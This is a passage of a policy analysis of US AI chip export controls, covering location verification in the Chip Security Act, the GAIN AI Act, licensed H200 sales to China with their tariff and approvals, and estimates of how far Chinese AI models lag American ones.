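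The reporting clause, however, became weaker between March and June. Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That version required a final rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks, while Huizenga's June text has "may include". The committee's version also called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text ties it to whatever Commerce recommends after its own assessment. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment. The longest delay in the Senate bill was three years.

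The June text also does not apply to chips inside the United States. If Nvidia put the software only on chips meant for export, a smuggler who pretended to buy for an American customer would receive chips without it. The smuggling method that the Justice Department described in December 2025 included this pretence. Nvidia could avoid the problem by installing the software on all its data-centre chips, but the amendment would not require this.

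In November 2026 negotiators were considering the measure and two other chip bills for the Senate's defence bill, and none of the three had become law.

### How response time limits a chip's location

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. This is much harder to cheat than having the chip report its own position, because a smuggler could falsify the report. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

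A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and both the network equipment and the chip add delay. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows.

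For complete certainty, the calculation should use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because a smuggler could use a radio link for part of the route. A 10-millisecond reply then means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that still rules out China, because Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southern island province. The same reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out China, whose nearest part is only about 830 kilometres away. The Bangkok server would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds on the fibre calculation, or 5.5 on the stricter one. Servers near China therefore have to be close to the chips they check, and using several servers together can narrow the area further.

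A fast, correctly signed response to the test is strong evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one could mean either that the chip is in Shenzhen or that a Malaysian data centre has a poor connection. A chip that never responds might be in China, broken or disconnected. Someone would still have to investigate slow or missing responses, and BIS has few people to do it.

The proof also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler extracted it, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer the location check in place of a chip in China. Extracting one key would be difficult, and extracting thousands would be much harder, unless a software flaw exposed them all. The check also has to be repeated, since a chip that passes in January can leave the country in February. Location verification does nothing about remote access, because a Chinese company can use a chip over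 the internet without moving it.

### Inspections and company attestations

An inspector can check things that a location signal doesn't show, for example whether the company in the building is the one on the order form. Inspections also work at sites with no outside connection, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says on-site audits would protect such sites from having to go online. But inspectors visit rarely, and according to the charges in the $2.5 billion case, dummy servers fooled them. A dummy could not have signed a random number sent by a landmark server, so the two methods work best together, with an inspector choosing machines and testing whether each can sign a number.

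Rehman criticises the bill for calling inspections "periodic", because a company that knows the date can bring chips back or hide evidence. Commerce could order surprise visits under the same wording, but it would not have to.

In an attestation, a company declares that it still has all its chips. Attestations cost little and are fairly reliable when they come from a large American cloud company that runs its own foreign data centres and would risk its whole business by lying. They are nearly worthless from a shell company. Huizenga's amendment would therefore accept them only from American companies, their subsidiaries and others that Commerce considers reliable. The American companies would also have to certify continuous control over the chips, including repair and disposal.

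That leaves response-time tests and inspections for the buyers most likely to smuggle. A September 2026 CSET study found that the tests were the most cost-effective option, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes controls earlier in the supply chain. The government would certify chip distributors, require the use of approved shipping companies and replace paper documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. CSIS thinks smuggling is probably more common than officials suspect, because they underestimate how well smuggling methods work in combination. These controls would make the first shipment more secure, but they could not detect a buyer who takes proper delivery and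 moves the chips six months later.

### "No backdoors"

The main security objection is that any feature that lets an outsider query a chip also gives hackers a target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that the bill could create new weaknesses in American chips. In August 2025, days after China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, the company published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* In it, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote that a built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws.

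This is a strong argument against a kill switch, because anyone who learned to trigger one could shut down chips in hospitals or banks as easily as smuggled ones. It is a weaker argument against a response-time test, which sends a signed number and does not need to read a customer's data or control the chip. Reber distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder. But a test that users could switch off would not catch many smugglers. A compulsory test falls somewhere between Reber's two categories.

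Huizenga's amendment partly addresses this by stating that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, any physical change to hardware, or a feature that stops chips working outside a set area. But it does not forbid Commerce from requiring these under other powers, so it might not reassure a wary foreign buyer much.

The objection about trust is harder to settle. A data-centre owner in Riyadh may not want the US government to keep a record of its chips, however safe the software is. Beijing also objected in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Supporters can reply that tracking might make American chips easier to get. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois seller with a base in Malaysia, said the company would adopt Nvidia's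 tracking software if that helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Under the June text, Commerce would also have to take into account foreign laws on privacy and on keeping data within a country. It could waive the requirements only if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers could not deal with the competition from untracked foreign chips. Commerce would first have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis.

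### Could Nvidia do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations also wanted companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before any requirement took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called this a Catch-22, since nobody could validate a system worldwide without first deploying it. It added that prototypes already ran on H100s and that Nvidia had called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

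The industry had a reasonable case against the original 180-day deadline, because tracking technology can be feasible to develop and still not be ready for millions of chips in that time. Other companies' experience suggests the technology itself was less of a problem. Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Alphabet already used something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet controls those data centres and does not have to worry that their operators will cheat.

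Nvidia weakened the industry's case in December 2025 by announcing Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It checks the chips' health and uses cryptography to verify that nobody has tampered with them. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied with its "drop in the bucket" statement.

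Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the bill's requirements. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing. He is a cosponsor of the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's actions soon made it much more believable.

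On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software would verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), and Nvidia would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia was already under pressure over its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials were investigating for smuggling. In October, Dent (2026) had reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that officials saw gaps in Nvidia's checks on customers.

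Fleet Intelligence was monitoring more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. That scale is enough to refute the claim that tracking was untested, though it is only a tenth of the H20s that Nvidia made in 2024. The new requirement also covers only one kind of customer, so a shell company that claims to be a university or a manufacturer would fall outside it. Nvidia could also change its policy whenever it liked. Even Nvidia did not present the software as sufficient. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together.

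Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the chip could not connect until a check confirmed its licence was valid. A smuggled chip would then be of little use in a large cluster, whereas under the Chip Security Act it would keep working after BIS noticed it was missing. But blocking a chip from connecting is close to the kill switch that Nvidia rejected in August 2025, and would raise much stronger security objections.

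## Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026: the GAIN AI Act and H200 sales to China

On 9 October 2025 the US Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer AI chips to American buyers before exporting any to China. Congress dropped the act from the bill in December. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20. By May 2026 BIS had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Few had reached mainland China by November, mainly because the Chinese government would not let them in.

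### American buyers first

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have added a certificate to each application to export advanced AI chips to a "country of concern". According to Mondaq, the exporter would have had to declare that it had given American buyers the right to buy the chips first, that it had no backlog of American requests, and that it did not expect the export to create one. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* says the exporter would have had to make the offer through a public notice, and Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that it could not have given foreign customers a better price.

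To sell 50,000 H200s to Alibaba, for example, Nvidia would first have had to advertise them in the United States. If American companies had bought 30,000, Nvidia could have applied to export the other 20,000, but only if no American customer was still waiting.

The requirement covered about two dozen countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, as ExecutiveGov notes. An earlier version, from the start of September, would have put American buyers ahead of customers in allied countries as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*.

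The Republican senator Jim Banks led the bill with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, who said American startups should not have to queue behind "China's tech giants". On 6 November they also introduced it as a separate bill, with Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer among the cosponsors (U.S. Congress' *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025)). *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, describes a split between Republicans who distrust China and the technology industry. But Microsoft, which buys huge numbers of AI chips and would have gained first claim on them, supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it.

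Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans in September to drop the GAIN AI Act. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that the administration thought the bill would undermine its strategy of selling American chips worldwide and conflict with its recent deals over sales to China. Sacks also warned that China was quickly becoming less reliant on American chips. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones.

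If Nvidia was right about that, the certificate would have meant some paperwork and a delay, but few lost sales. If American customers were in fact waiting for chips, Nvidia would have had a backlog most of the time, and the certificate would have effectively banned sales to China. Nvidia had been able to sell every AI chip that TSMC could make, which suggests that the second case was closer to the truth.

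CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* objected that the act would revive key features of the AI Diffusion Rule and cover even older chips. The comparison is loose, because the Diffusion Rule mainly restricted sales to friendly countries and gave American buyers no right to buy first. The objection about older chips is stronger, because exporters would have had to follow the same steps for chips that few Americans still wanted.

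The House had left the act out of its defence bill, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. In early December, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, sources expected them to leave it out, and they did. Within days Trump had approved sales of the H200 to China. American companies were still buying that chip, so the act would have affected its sales to China more than those of the H20, which had almost no buyers elsewhere.

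### A faster chip for 25 per cent

The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has more memory and reads it faster.

| | H20 | H200 | H200 compared with H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,370 | 15,820 | 6.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.2 times |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 141 | 1.5 times |

The H20 was already good at inference, so the H200's main advantage is in training.

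Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia had made the same case for the H20. That case is somewhat stronger for the H200, because Chinese companies had no good domestic substitute for it in training AI models. For the same reason, H200 sales could add more to China's AI capabilities than H20 sales.

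Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, questioned the decision in a letter to Kessler. The H200 was more powerful than any chip the controls then allowed China to buy (Yang, *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*, 2025). At a committee hearing in January, members and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that the chips could greatly help China's AI industry and armed forces (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026). A week later the committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict such sales (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

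### The January 2026 rule

BIS put Trump's decision into effect with a rule that it announced on 13 January 2026, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence for each sale. But BIS would now consider applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips that met both of these limits:

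TPP below 21,000

total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second

The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, narrowly meets the TPP limit, while Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, exceeds it. After the H20 ban, IFP had wanted BIS to add memory bandwidth to its published thresholds. BIS now did so, but to identify chips it might allow.

The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also requires a chip to have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore could not use this route for a new chip designed for China, such as the B30A, which it had been developing. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* describes the B30A as more powerful than the H100.

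The rule also limits volume. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers, it could send China up to:

2,000,000 × 0.5 = 1,000,000 H200s

This limit protects American buyers only weakly, because it counts chips they bought years ago and so can allow large exports even when new chips are scarce. Two other conditions deal with scarcity directly. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, and that it will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for Americans. Neither condition mentions memory, although a memory shortage that delayed American orders would violate the first.

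In July 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said the rule incorporated the core principles of GAIN. That is fair on the backlog, but the rule does not require a public offer to American buyers, so a company that would have bought the chips may never hear of the sale. BIS can also change the rule without a vote in Congress.

An independent US-headquartered laboratory must check every shipment in the United States before export, though it may test a sample it chooses instead of every chip. It confirms that the chips' total processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed are no higher than the application states. This would catch a seller who shipped a better chip labelled as an H200, but it would not prevent misuse of a genuine H200.

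BIS relies on information about buyers. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users or companies on the Entity List, and that none of them will get remote access. It must describe how the buyer screens its customers and secures its premises. It must also list any customers in China, Russia and six other countries who will rent the chips over a network.

A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone the application does not name. Taken literally, this would stop Alibaba, a large cloud company, from publishing the weights of a model it trained on H200s, because anyone could download them. BIS did not say whether it meant the condition to cover published models. It promised to check exporters' statements routinely, but officials in Washington would find it hard to check how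 a data centre in Shanghai uses its chips.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, or if a seller wants to ship them to China from another country, as Baker McKenzie explains. The government needs this second restriction to collect its 25 per cent.

### How a tariff collects the money

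Nvidia could ship the H20 straight from Taiwan to China, but under the new policy it has to bring H200s to the United States first. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips in a proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). A chip declared at $30,000 would owe:

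$30,000 × 0.25 = $7,500

After the importer pays, a laboratory tests a sample and the exporter sends the shipment on to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out refunds. Companies can often avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which customs law treats as outside US customs territory. BIS requires the testing to take place inside that territory, so companies probably can't avoid the tariff this way. The tariff applies to the value declared at import, so it equals 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue only if that value matches the price the Chinese customer pays.

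Taxing imports avoids some of the legal objections to the 15 per cent payment for the H20, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The proclamation's official reason for the tariff, to help reduce American dependence on foreign chips, is less convincing. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. It therefore applies mostly to chips on their way to another country, which do not add to American dependence. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* concludes that the tariff appears to carry out Trump's deal on sales to China.

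The technical limits support that reading. The tariff applies to chips in two narrow ranges, one around the H200 and one around the MI325X. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory bandwidth of about 3,400 gigabytes a second is below the lower range, which starts at 4,500. In principle, Nvidia could therefore apply to sell H100s to China under the new policy and owe no tariff, though BIS could still refuse the licence.

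### 879,868 approvals

The licences came slowly at first. On 24 February 2026 a senior Commerce Department official, David Peters, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). The department had not approved any sales either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*.

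BIS normally keeps licences confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the numbers for the best-known buyers, which here include their subsidiaries.

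| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

These add up to 572,000, which leaves about 308,000 chips for other companies. If all the approved chips were as fast as the H200, they would have the computing power of 5.9 million H20s, about four and a half times that of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered before the April 2025 ban. The table includes 300,000 AMD chips. If they were all MI325Xs, AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 of that model to American customers to stay within the volume limit.

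None of this shows how many chips China received. The BIS tables, dated 11 May, marked the sales "Approved, not shipped". Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any. On 14 July Kessler told the committee there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS was still adding buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) attributes the low numbers to continued scrutiny in Washington and Beijing.

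### Beijing's import permits

Even when the US had licensed a sale, the Chinese buyer needed Beijing's permission to import the chips. In July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. This division makes sense if Beijing wanted to build up Huawei without holding back China's AI developers, because Huawei's software was unreliable in long training runs.

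In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s to enter China under its case-by-case import permits. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, also reports that most of the H200s the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong is one place where a company could keep those chips and obey both governments. It is outside the mainland, but US export rules treat it as part of China, so a buyer there can qualify for case-by-case US review.

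Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months, but Beijing had not approved large imports.

| 2026 | US export licences | Chinese import permits | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
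| February | None reported | None reported | None |
| May | 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips | None reported | None reported |
| July | More buyers approved | Fewer than 200,000 H200s under discussion | "Very few" H200s |
| August | No new total | Case-by-case permits for H200s | First H200s under the permits |
| November | About two dozen companies cleared for H200s | No large-scale approval | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies |

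The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the official record. In July Kessler called the number of chips shipped "trivial", and Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, makes clear that this included Hong Kong. Nearly the whole stockpile must therefore have arrived in less than four months. It would also have needed new licences, because at least 300,000 of the chips approved by May were AMD's, which means no more than about 580,000 were Nvidia's. Both are possible, but the estimate depends on two unnamed people.

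If the number is right and the chips came through the United States as the rule requires, someone has already paid the 25 per cent on them and cannot get it back. Nvidia said in November that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

Even if ten companies had received 10,000 H200s each, the total would be only about a ninth of the chips that BIS had approved by May. Still, 10,000 H200s would matter to a single developer, which could use them to repeat V3's pre-training in 11 days at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved. But a training run of 10^26 operations would take almost ten months on 10,000 H200s at 40 per cent of peak speed, compared with about 39 days on 75,000.

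Chinese companies clearly wanted more Nvidia chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. This demand supports Nvidia's claim that Chinese developers prefer its chips when they can get them. But the Chinese government decided how many they could have, as it had with the H20.

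### How BIS cleared the licences

If BIS really had approved nothing by 24 February, it cleared almost 880,000 chips in the 11 weeks to 11 May. That fits The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

On 7 November the New York Times reported that BIS had cleared New Matrix, a 17-month-old company, to assemble H200s into servers, although its listed address in Beijing was an empty office with wires hanging from the ceiling. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, says corporate records linked two of New Matrix's main owners to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with Wise Road. In September the newspaper had found an apparently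 unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

BIS had told sellers in May 2025 to watch for buyers like New Matrix, and it is reasonable to expect BIS to make similar checks itself. An empty office does not prove that the company is a front, and New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper. The House committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales.

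A BIS spokesman told The New York Times that the bureau carefully reviews every application for security risks and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers that year. Nvidia replied that it "makes no sense" for China's military to depend on American technology. That argument is less convincing for chips than for weapons that need spare parts for decades, because the military could train a model once and keep a copy of the weights.

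Chris McGuire, the former US official who had argued for keeping the controls, objected that over 30 per cent of the chips had gone to companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD do account for 31 per cent of the chips approved, or 272,000 of 879,868. But McGuire spoke of chips "shipped", which the records do not support, and the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

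The January rule also does not exclude a company just for being on that list. It excludes companies that are on the Entity List or meet BIS's own definition of a military user, so BIS could have followed its rule and still approved sales to Alibaba. The rule's safeguards then depend on what Alibaba does with the chips and whom it lets use them, and BIS learns about both mainly from the exporter and the buyer. Chips can also leave the approved route before reaching the buyer. Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had already moved small quantities of H200s by indirect routes.

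## August 2025 to December 2026: later evidence on what the controls did

In early 2025, supporters of the controls expected Chinese models to fall more than 7–10 months behind American ones once American companies had installed Blackwell chips. That had not happened by December 2026, when the best Chinese models were two to eight months behind by most measures. The supporters' expectations about chip supply were more accurate. Chinese developers still complained of having too few chips, and Huawei's output remained far below Nvidia's. Large licensed sales of American chips would have made these results a poor test of the predictions, but few H20s or H200s reached mainland China after April 2025.

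### What the US government measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Its first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", but the announcement did not estimate the gap in months.

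CAISI (2026) did so for DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. It chose nine tests in five fields before seeing the results and gave each field equal weight. Then it borrowed a method from school examinations, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between a model's ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of:

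3^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

Both results are possible because the gap varies enormously from test to test.

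| Test | V4 Pro, per cent | GPT-5.5, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97 | 96–100 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 71 |

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public. Unpublished tests are better evidence because developers can train towards a public test, and its questions can also end up in training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in 17 tests, with open models (those with published weights) 4–6 months behind the best closed models on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Exposure to public tests cannot fully explain V4 Pro's results, because it also did badly on hacking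 challenges from a public website.

The Commerce Department had an interest in a large American lead, as Lutnick's remark suggests. But CAISI published its method and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly. Its choice to give hacking a fifth of the weight matters more, because someone who mainly wants help with mathematics would notice little difference between the two models.

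### Other estimates of the lag

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones, with a range of four to 14. Epoch's scores suggest that the gap widened in late 2025. An Alibaba model scored about 145 in July. Alibaba's next large model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V3.2 all scored about the same between September and December, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 in April, so V3.2 was more than seven months behind. Individual scores are uncertain by three points or more, which is too little to explain a nine-point gap.

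The gap seems to have narrowed again in 2026. Most of the later estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States because Chinese companies make the best open models. These estimates leave out any closed Chinese model that is better.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If the next one came four months after K3.1 Pro, the lag would reach about six months before falling, and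 would average about four months over that period.

That happens to match Epoch AI's average for open models between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar result from the length of the software tasks that models can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, and that length had been doubling every 5.5 months:

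5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, found that the figure for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but few such trends hold for that long.

| Estimate | Model compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
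| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open models | 4 on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, by length of task | 4.4 |
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 2.1 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a month later | 3.1 |

Even the direction of the trend depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap was smallest around R1's release and grew afterwards. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that the gap peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek's V3 and shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. It puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI's estimate is eight months.

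Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret because it depends on the test. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who had put the gap at 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, the state-owned China Daily was reporting about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). If both models score above 95 on an easy test, there may only be room for a gap of 3 points. CAISI's results for a single pair of models include gaps of zero and 39 points.

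Hacking ability matters here because BIS had cited cyberattacks as a reason for the controls. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testers examined Kimi K3, partly by asking it to turn known software flaws into working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, has since released a stronger model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of that length for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Even a lag of half a year leaves defenders little time to fix their software.

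Together, these measurements count against the prediction that the lag would grow. CAISI's estimate, the least favourable to China, falls within the range Dario Amodei gave in January 2025, and most of the others fall below that range. The measurements don't show what the lag would have been without the controls.

### DeepSeek's chips after R1

DeepSeek's experience in 2025 is better evidence that chips mattered. In August, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Ascends for inference, and missed the model's planned May release. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who said that slow work on the training data also contributed to the delay. The account fits the earlier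 reports that Huawei's software was unreliable in long training runs.

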